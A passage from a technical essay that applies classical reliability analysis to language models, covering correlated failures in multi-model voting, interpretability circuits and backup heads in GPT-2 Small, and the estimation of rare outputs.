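Suppose that all three models get 80% of requests right and each has an even chance on the other 20%. Each model still fails on 10% of requests, but two of them fail together on 5% instead of 1%. The vote fails on half of the hard requests, or 10% of the total, so it is no more reliable than a single model. If instead one request in six is hard and each model fails on 60% of those, a single model again fails on 10% of all requests, but a vote of three fails on 10.8% and a vote of very many on nearly 16.7%.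 Eckhardt and Lee also found cases in which adding versions makes the system worse.

Programs written using different methods can in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent. If two groups of programmers each use a different method, the probability that a program from one group and a program from the other both fail on the same input is the product of the groups' average failure probabilities plus the covariance of their $\theta$. The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

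In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) looked for such diversity by repeating the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were close to the frontier in early 2026. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many pairs written by different agents or in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

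Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 per million tests for single programs to 131 for votes of three. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed about 0.3 times per million. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which caused 56% of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures per million tests, so discarding the bad one would have achieved most of what voting did. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

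### Two copies of one model

Language models, unlike the very reliable programs Butler and Finelli had in mind, fail often enough for researchers to count their joint failures directly. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) counted them in 18,000 retail and financial missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent did its part and handed over to another, and ordinary code scored both agents.

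In 6,000 of the missions, both agents used the same model, Mistral Small. The first agent failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. The second agent failed 92% of the time when the first failed, and only 1.4% of the time when the first succeeded. If a mission had needed only one agent to succeed, the pair would have been less than one percentage point more reliable than the better agent alone.

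The same dependence helps when agents work in series, as it does for the steps within one agent. Both agents succeeded on 59.7% of missions, whereas multiplying their success rates gives 38%.

In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can also cause the second one's. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore tested agents that worked side by side without seeing each other's output. Two copies of Mistral Small both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions on which at least one failed, compared with 90% in the handoff. Most of the overlap thus occurs even when neither agent can mislead the other.

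They also replaced the second agent's model. The odds ratio compares the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed with the odds after the first has succeeded, and is 1 if failures are independent. It was 784 for two copies of the same model, 131 when the second agent used a smaller model from Mistral, and 107 when it used one from Google. Changing the model clearly reduced the dependence in all three layouts they tested, but changing the vendor as well made no consistent further difference. Even with Google's model, both agents failed on 33% of missions, compared with the 14% expected if their failures were independent.

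Varun Bhardwaj works at the company Qualixar, and the two co-authors are independent researchers. They wrote both the agents' rules and the code that scored the agents. They tried only one replacement model from each vendor, and all three models are small and far weaker than the best current ones. In a separate run, the much stronger Grok 4.5 went first and failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions, but the Mistral agent that followed also failed on all 33. Because Grok handed its work to the Mistral agent, Grok's mistakes may have caused some of those failures.

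Evidence from stronger models also suggests that combining models from different vendors doesn't help much. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. On a mixture of fairly easy questions, it averaged 0.53 for models from the same vendor and 0.46 for models from different vendors. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies models that judge which of two answers is better. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different vendors, and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. For pairs of one leading model and one open-weight model, it was only 0.07.

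The low figure for unequal pairs is consistent with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found earlier that more accurate models share more of their errors. A developer who wants models with independent errors may therefore have to accept a weaker model and a higher error rate from it.

### What pairs can't reveal

A correlation of 0.42 between models that each fail on 10% of requests means that each pair fails together on about 4.8%. This still doesn't determine how often a vote of three fails. The probability that at least two models fail is the sum of the three pair probabilities minus twice the probability $t$ that all three fail:

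$$P(\text{vote fails}) = 3 \times 0.048 - 2t .$$

Since $t$ can range from 0 to 4.8%, the vote can fail on between 4.8% and about 14% of requests. To narrow this range, the developer has to measure how often all three fail together.

Analysts often fill the gap by fitting a model of how the agents depend on one another. A common one, the Gaussian copula, gives each agent a hidden score, partly shared with the other agents, and assumes that the scores follow a joint normal distribution. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example in which three agents each succeed on 60% of missions and every pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The fitted model gives a 39.2% chance that all three succeed, but another distribution with the same frequencies for single agents and pairs gives 33.0%.

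They simulated data from that other distribution and used the fitted model to calculate a lower limit on the chance that all three succeed. The limit was supposed to lie below the true value in 95% of simulations. It did in 36% with 250 missions, 7% with 500 and 1% with 2,000. More data made the limit less reliable because it moved closer to 39.2%, the wrong value. When the data came from the assumed distribution, the limit lay below the true value in 94% to 96% of simulations, but the single and pair frequencies can't be used to tell which distribution the data came from.

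A safer method assumes nothing about whether the agents tend to fail together. Four agents have 16 possible combinations of success and failure. Linear programming finds the assignment of probabilities to those combinations that gives the lowest reliability while matching the measured frequencies within their margins of error. If the analyst knows only that each of the four agents succeeds 75% of the time, the lowest possible chance that all of them succeed is zero. Measuring how often pairs and trios succeed together can raise that minimum.

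Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the method on four copies of one model over 717 missions. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them. Using only how often each copy and each pair succeeded, the method gave a lower bound of 24.6% on this rate with 95% confidence, and adding the trios raised the bound to 41.2%. But simply counting the missions on which all four succeeded gives a lower bound of about 50%. The method is therefore useful only if the four agents have never run together, for instance when a team has tested every trio but not the full group.

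When models answer separately, the failures of any voting rule are usually easy to count. The developer sends the same requests to every model once, stores the answers, and can then apply any voting rule to them without running the models again. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible three-model votes in this way. Stored answers can't be reused like this for agents that read one another's output, because replacing one agent changes what the others receive.

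### When 67 models are all wrong

A study of a large pool of models shows how much the pair measurements can miss. In June 2026, Chen, of the company KAIKAKU, tested 67 models from 21 vendors, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small open-weight models. Leading vendors have since released better models, but this is the broadest of the recent studies and the closest to the current frontier. Chen measured how often all the models get the same question wrong, in which case no vote that must pick one of their answers can be right.

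On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%. The predicted and measured rates agree by construction for two models, but in Chen's data the gap between them widened steadily as the pool grew. A small group of problems that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern, because it hardly affects the correlations between pairs but keeps the joint failure rate of a large pool from falling below the group's share of the problems.

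The 17 problems are limited evidence, because the 95% interval for the rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1% and the grading is a possible common cause. A wrong answer key or an overly strict format check counts against every model at once, and Chen had already replaced one grading program because it marked wordy answers wrong. Some of the failures may also come from the test conditions, since the best model in the pool scored only 83.6%, while developers had been reporting scores above 95% on this benchmark since early 2025.

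The question format also matters. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess right. These lucky guesses make the pool look more diverse than it is, and they don't help a vote because the models that guess right are in the minority.

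In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If wrong answers were spread across the options, a minority of correct models could still win the vote, and even when they lost, the disagreement would warn the user.

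Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they estimate quantities. For $n$ estimates with equal error variance and correlation $\rho$, the average is as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. Thirty estimates are then worth 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.69.

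Chen also tried every three-model vote among 15 of the models. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. When the members were about equally good, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model.

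### A vote on chemical hazards, with a voter that can fail

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tried to predict the reliability of a whole voting system from tests of its members. They had three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, read pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the official hazard statements for a substance. A program kept each statement that a majority of the models listed. None of the models represents the current frontier, since the first two were inexpensive models from 2025 and the third is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

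Each model read the pages for each of nine substances ten times. On substances with a single hazard statement, no model failed. On the others, GPT-5-mini failed on none of 70 runs, Gemini on 7 of 69 and Qwen on 30 of 70. The vote failed on 1 of 70 runs.

The voter is a part too, and it is in series with all the models. If it fails with probability $v$, and at least two models fail with probability $\Phi$, the system fails with probability

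$$v + (1-v)\,\Phi .$$

In the example of three independent models that each fail on 10% of requests, a voter that fails 5% of the time raises the system's failure rate from 2.8% to 7.7%. If the voter fails more than 7.4% of the time, a single model is more reliable than the system. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a voter failing 5% of the time would remove most of their system's advantage over Gemini alone.

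Their estimate also needs an operational profile, since the failures depend on the kind of substance. They assumed that 20% of requests concern substances with one statement and 80% concern the rest. A team with a usage log could do better. If $m$ of $M$ logged requests are of one kind, the expected share of that kind lies between

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s} ,$$

where the analyst chooses $s$ to set how much weight prior opinion gets. With $s = 2$, 2 requests out of 10 give a range of 17% to 33%, and 200 out of 1,000 give 20.0% to 20.2%. The analyst then carries this range into the estimate for the system instead of settling on one figure. In the hazard study, letting the share of single-statement substances vary between 5% and 35% widened the range for the system's failure probability from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

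Tunctürk and colleagues predicted that the system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests, assuming independent failures and a voter that fails once in 1,000 times. The range fitted to the observed votes was 1.2% to 5.0%, and the range for GPT-5-mini alone was 0.05% to 3.6%. The prediction was therefore roughly right but somewhat pessimistic, and voting had no clear advantage over GPT-5-mini, the best model. These ranges reflect different prior assumptions and don't include chance variation.

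If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both would be expected to fail on about three of the 70 runs, but they never failed together. This is only weak evidence that they fail together no more often than independent models would, because all of Gemini's failures were on one of the seven substances and all of Qwen's were on three. If those substances were picked at random, there would be a 57% chance of no overlap. If Gemini's difficult substance had been one of Qwen's, the vote could have failed on up to 10% of those runs, or 8% of all requests.

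Tunctürk and colleagues examined the effect of a common cause using a beta factor, but they applied it to the failures of the best model, GPT-5-mini. Since that model never failed, even the maximum setting raised the upper end of the predicted range only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The dependence that matters is between the two weaker models, because they can outvote GPT-5-mini.

The one failed vote began with a server error, which the calculation didn't include. The error lost Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and Qwen missed a statement. The vote tolerates one such miss only when all three models answer. Leaving out the server error is the same kind of omission as the relay missing from the water supply.

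The study's main weakness is that it covers only nine substances, which the researchers didn't choose at random. The ten readings of each page aren't independent requests, and when Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–34% and the predicted range for the vote to 5–41%. We therefore can't tell from the data which is more reliable, and more readings of the same pages wouldn't change that. To show with 95% confidence that the vote fails on fewer than 5% of requests, they would need to test about 60 different substances, drawn from actual use, and see no failures.

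## Parts found inside a language model by switching them off

A vote treats each language model as a single part. To find out why a model fails, researchers can look for parts inside it. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number in it and rerun any calculation with one piece changed. But even a small model has more than a hundred million of these numbers, and reading them doesn't show which ones matter for a given task. Researchers therefore switch pieces off and see what changes, as Netflix's engineers did with their services.

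### A circuit for choosing the right name

A standard test case is GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer. For each token (a word or a fragment of one), it keeps a list of 768 numbers, and twelve layers add to these numbers in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities.

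Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this model completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. One example begins with Mary and John going to a store and stops after "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

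The simplest way to ablate a head, or switch it off, is to set its output to zero. But later parts of the model may rely on the output's usual level, so zeroing it can cause extra damage. Wang and colleagues instead replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This average still carries the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it is. To trace connections, they replaced only what one head sends to one destination, starting from the model's output and working backwards.

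The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Four others pass this information on and steer attention away from "John". Three heads called name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name movers lower the correct name's score, perhaps because this reduces the penalty for confident mistakes in training.

Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit except the MLPs, and the average margin was still 87% of the full model's. Researchers call this property faithfulness. It compares averages, so errors can cancel. A circuit whose margin was 3 too high on half of the sentences and 3 too low on the other half would have a perfect score, although it might choose the wrong name far more often than the model.

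### What it means for a head to fail

Unlike a pump, an attention head doesn't wear out, and it produces the same output every time it is given the same sentence. Its failure rate is the share of inputs on which it does the wrong thing, for example when a name mover copies "John". That share depends on the operational profile, as it does for any software.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to find inputs that should cause errors. Since the model picks the name that hasn't been repeated, they added a sentence that repeated the right one, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. If a tenth of the inputs in use repeated the right name in this way, the overall failure rate would be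 3.0%, more than four times the original rate, even though none of the heads had changed.

A sentence like this can also produce a common-cause failure. The same four heads steer all three name movers, so an input that causes errors in those four can cause errors in all three name movers at once. Heads that compensate for one another when a researcher removes one may therefore still fail together in use. Ablation can't measure how often that happens, because it tests the removal of a head, a failure that doesn't occur in a deployed model.

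The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 Small 300 prompts of the same kind and required the next word to be exactly the right name. The model passed 79.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' test, which required only that the right name have a higher logit than the other name. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which one person gave the other "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. One possible reason is that "the" naturally follows "gave the keys to", and the strict rule would count it as a failure even if the model had identified the right person.

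Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked for an internal cause of the failures. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activity as thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The feature most strongly associated with failure was one for cryptographic keys, which was active on 42 of the 61 failed prompts and only 3 of the 239 successful ones. When they switched it off on the 45 prompts about keys, the number of correct answers fell from three to two. The feature had detected the word "keys" and was not, on its own, the reason for the failures, although observation alone would have made it look like a convincing explanation.

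Classical reliability calculations also require each part to be either working or failed, but an attention head raises or lowers the logits by varying amounts. The analyst has to choose a threshold below which a head counts as failed, and the model's structure doesn't determine where that threshold should be.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The margin fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search on the ablated model, found other heads moving the right name to the output, and labelled the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like name movers even in the intact model, while the other four behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

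Similarly, the model could still do the task when any one MLP other than the first was ablated, but could no longer do it when all the later ones were ablated together. A researcher who tested them one at a time would have concluded that almost none mattered.

Faithfulness can't reveal such omissions. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences, but the worst set they found by searching produced a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

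### Removing pieces and restoring them

Redundancy hides parts for a simple reason. Suppose a result depends on two pieces. A researcher can run the model normally and remove one piece at a time. Or the researcher can start from a corrupted run, with the names in the sentence changed so that the model no longer favours "Mary", and restore one piece's original output at a time. The two procedures find different things:

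| How the two pieces combine | Removing one from a working run | Restoring one in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Series: both needed | The result disappears, so the test finds both | Nothing changes, so the test finds neither |
| Redundant: either is enough | Nothing changes, so the test finds neither | The result returns, so the test finds both |
| Additive: each contributes a share | The result weakens, so the test finds both | The result partly returns, so the test finds both |

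Researchers in this field call these AND, OR and ADDER gates. The names describe success, as in a success diagram, so an OR gate here corresponds to an AND gate in a fault tree.

The table covers a single gate that leads straight to the output. The water supply is harder to analyse because water needs the controller and at least one of the two pumps. Removing one part at a time therefore identifies the controller but neither pump. Restoring one part at a time, with everything else off, identifies none of the parts.

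Testing combinations of heads would solve the problem but soon requires a lot of computation. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only after removing three particular heads together. They arrived at that triple by disabling every known route at once, which is also how Alvaro and colleagues found fallbacks at Netflix.

### Automatic searches

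*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it permanently cuts the connection.

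On a task where GPT-2 Small has to give a year later than the one in the prompt, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the name task, ACDC usually missed the negative name movers because it is designed to find parts that help the model do the task.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from written programs, so the true circuits were known. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced activity with zeros, but it did poorly when it used values from corrupted inputs, the method Conmy and colleagues generally prefer. A researcher who didn't already know the circuits couldn't have known which replacement to trust.

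These tests provide little evidence about redundancy, but the steps of the algorithm show what happens at an OR gate. When two connections are redundant, ACDC cuts the first one it tests, since this changes nothing. The second is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit contains only the connection tested second. Someone who used this circuit as a parts list would mistake a redundant part for one in series and overestimate how often the system fails.

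In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure both the effect of removing each connection from a normal run and the effect of restoring it in a corrupted one. A connection that matters only when removed belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only when restored belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters both ways belongs to an ADDER gate. The two tests have to work together, because if they were run as separate step-by-step searches, the redundant connection that the removal search happened to keep would appear on both lists and look additive.

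Chen and colleagues added the combined test to ACDC and two other search methods and tried it on three tasks in GPT-2 Small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing circuits found with the test did more damage to the model than removing circuits of the same size found without it, as expected if they contained more of the redundant parts. Repeated searches also produced more similar circuits. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, the average disagreement between two runs fell by about 22 connections for ACDC and about 90 for a method called EdgePruning. In the circuits ACDC recovered for the name task, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions, as an engineer would expect of redundant and series parts respectively.

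The new circuits were no more faithful than the old ones, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes it hard to demonstrate a practical advantage. But faithfulness depends on how well a circuit performs with all its parts working, when a redundant part isn't needed. The mix of gates also varied with the search method, which is a more serious problem for reliability work. In the same model, ACDC found roughly equal numbers of all three kinds while EdgePruning found far more additive connections, so at least one method is wrong about the model's layout.

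### Self-repair and counterweights

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so that it learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. In the paper's examples, ablating an attention layer while the model recalled a fact made a later attention layer contribute more, which partly offset the ablation. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

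When one part of a language model is switched off, other parts can compensate, which McGrath and colleagues called self-repair. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of this effect to the rescaling of activity before the output and part to a small number of neurons. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that a language model does not repair itself when its main part is ablated, or switched off. They argue that the parts that seem to compensate were already counteracting the main part, and that ablation only removes what they were counteracting.

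To test this, they varied the main piece's signal gradually instead of deleting it. They took pairs of statements, one true and one false, that a model had to judge. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the main piece has its normal value, 0 when its value is halfway between those for the two statements, and $-1$ when it has the value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much another piece $r$ contributed to the right verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

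$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the piece contributes more as the main signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, it passes the signal on, and they call it a relay.

One neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B could be mistaken for a backup. Its fitted line for true statements is $-0.33 - 0.73\lambda$, so it lowers the right verdict's margin by 1.06 in normal operation ($\lambda = 1$) and by 0.33 at the neutral dose ($\lambda = 0$). An analyst who compared the two would find an "improvement" of 0.73 after the ablation and might label the neuron a backup, although it still lowers the margin. The neuron begins to support the right verdict only when the main signal points more than about halfway towards the wrong one.

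Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 small units, such as single neurons, downstream of the main ones in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between reasonably well.

They then studied GPT-2 Small on the name task, with two of the name movers as the main piece. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five of them were backup name movers. One of the negative name movers had by far the steepest slope, $-0.89$, while the slopes of the five backup heads add up to only about $-0.31$. Much of what looks like backup on this task may therefore be a negative name mover suppressing the correct name less.

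There is good evidence that the response is smooth and permanent, but it doesn't establish that the response is linear. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, and a curve predicted the responses to them better than a straight line did. The law also breaks down when the signal goes beyond full reversal. Ahmad and colleagues selected their 81 units because they had a recognisable link to words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other units. The evidence from GPT-2 Small comes from ten heads and one task.

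A reliability calculation depends more on whether a piece can carry the function after a loss than on whether it switches on or responds in proportion to the loss. A standby pump that speeds up gradually as the main pump slows down is still redundant. Removing both pieces together would show whether the second can carry the function. Suppose a head contributes 4 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Without the head, the counterweight's effect and the margin both fall to 0, a loss of 3 instead of 4. Removing the counterweight as well changes nothing, so it was never a backup. Now suppose a head contributes 3 and a true backup contributes 2, but only once the head is gone. Removing the head leaves a margin of 2, and removing both leaves 0.

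Some of GPT-2 Small's heads are probably redundant by this standard. The model kept 95% of its margin after losing all three name movers. Weaker opposition from the negative heads can't by itself produce a preference for "Mary", so something else must have been supplying it, either all along or in response to the loss. Wang and colleagues also found that every head in their circuit mattered once some set of other heads was removed, though for some heads the effect was only about 1% of the original margin.

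In normal operation, the system does better without a part that opposes the right answer, just as DynamoDB would have done better without the slow Enactor. Analysts who list such a part as redundant will underestimate the failure rate, because they are counting a spare the system doesn't have.

Ablation also doesn't give every sentence the same dose, so averaging the results over a test mixes different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose each sentence receives when a researcher replaces a head's output with its average. The median dose was close to neutral for both name movers they examined, but for one of them, 40% of the sentence pairs received a dose outside the range in which the law holds.

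### How many circuits fit the same network

The paired and lopsided machines had identical failure records, but disabling a known part could tell them apart. Researchers can disable any part of a neural network, yet several explanations can still pass every test they normally apply.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the function perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 535.8 different ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

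They also worked in the other direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding steps in the algorithm. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

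These are toy networks, and a language model has to use the same pieces for a vast number of tasks, so it may have less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. The network has only one wiring diagram, which is fully known, but the simplified account of it is not unique, and many of the 85 circuits may be different fragments of one redundant mechanism. Any of them will predict the network's ordinary output, but they can give different predictions of what happens after someone removes a neuron, which a parts list has to get right.

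### Analysts who make different choices

In practice, an analyst sees only one circuit, which depends on a series of reasonable decisions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about GPT-2 Small's name task, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the kind of ablation and the measure of success, using only options from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the chosen threshold. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

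The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the behaviour came from many connections in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) was that it came from a few connections in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections.

Much of this comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 connections to 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections that lies inside one of 200 has an overlap of 5% by this measure, although the two don't conflict. A mechanism that runs from early heads to late ones, like the one Wang and colleagues describe, can also look "early" or "late" depending on how many connections the analyst keeps.

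Mahale's stricter and more informative comparison used circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, yet 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the searches do find something real. But the largest circuits always produced the same statement, which lowers the average disagreement. Among circuits of 10 connections, which are small enough for people to read, 45% of pairs disagreed.

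How similar two circuits appear also depends on how analysts compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs and compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of one in which 75% of the weights were zero. Many attention heads had tied importance scores. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, the two models seemed to share most of their important heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

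A circuit can still help correctly predict which inputs a given fault will affect, even if it isn't the only possible circuit. In the same study, some pieces belonged to the circuit for proofs that combine several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these pieces in the sparse model reduced its accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on its accuracy on single-rule proofs.

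### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial remedy for this instability. Their method deletes each example sentence with probability $p$, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a piece if more than a share $\tau$ of the searches would select it, excludes it if more than $\tau$ would reject it, and otherwise makes no decision. Every decision it does make then stays the same, with high confidence, if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

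$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

examples. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, the guarantee covers five changes, but each search sees only about a tenth of the examples. If the method deleted only half of them, $r$ would be zero and there would be no guarantee at all.

In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. This suggests many of the discarded connections reflected chance features of the example set.

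The guarantee covers stability but not uniqueness, so a search that always keeps the same one of two redundant connections would pass. It also covers only changes to the examples, the choice that mattered least in Mahale's study. Fixing the sample of prompts reduced the disagreement between statements by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while fixing the measure of success reduced it by 14 points. Two analysts with certified circuits could therefore still disagree because they used different measures.

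### What a failure calculation can take from a circuit

Not all researchers in the field aim for a complete explanation. In the November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat complete understanding as only one of six research directions. They also consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

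Circuits partly supply the first two of the five inputs to a classical reliability calculation. For a narrow task in a small model, they list the parts and show which feed into which. The list is probably incomplete, and determining which parts are redundant requires testing several at once.

Circuits give only hints about the third input, the dependence between failures. They can show that several heads rely on the same earlier ones, as the name movers do, but not how often those heads fail on the same sentence. Researchers are better placed to measure this than the engineers of the water supply, since they can record every head's output on every sentence and count how often two heads fail together. Most work on circuits has measured average effects instead.

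The remaining inputs, the parts' failure rates and the conditions of use, have to come from elsewhere. Without them, a circuit gives a much less precise estimate of reliability than counting failures does. GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name in about 700 of 100,000 test sentences. This count gives a failure rate on such sentences of about 0.7%, with a relative error of about 4%, which is far more precise than any calculation from the 26 heads in its circuit.

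The circuit did help identify where the failure rate might be much higher, which a count over ordinary sentences would not have shown. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the sentences with a repeated name without the circuit. But knowing that the model relies on detecting repetition gave them a reason to test those sentences separately, and the failure rate was 33 times as high as for ordinary sentences.

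## Estimating language model outputs too rare to sample

GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name often enough for testers to measure its failure rate by counting errors, but counting doesn't work for much rarer failures. A tester who sees no failure in 65,000 runs can't tell a failure probability of one in a million from one in a billion, and a model that answers billions of requests may produce either kind of failure. If access to a network's internals can improve failure estimates, it should do so for these rare failures.

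Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a test with known answers. Given a model $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs and a target token $t$, the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t] .$$

The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so only the input is random. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, each of which stores 512 numbers per token. Their eight input distributions drew each token independently, for example from hexadecimal strings, Python code or Spanish text. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution through each model, and chose up to 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, so few that plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of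 zero.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, $q$, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the change. If an input has probability $p(x)$ in the original distribution, each hit counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a hit, because

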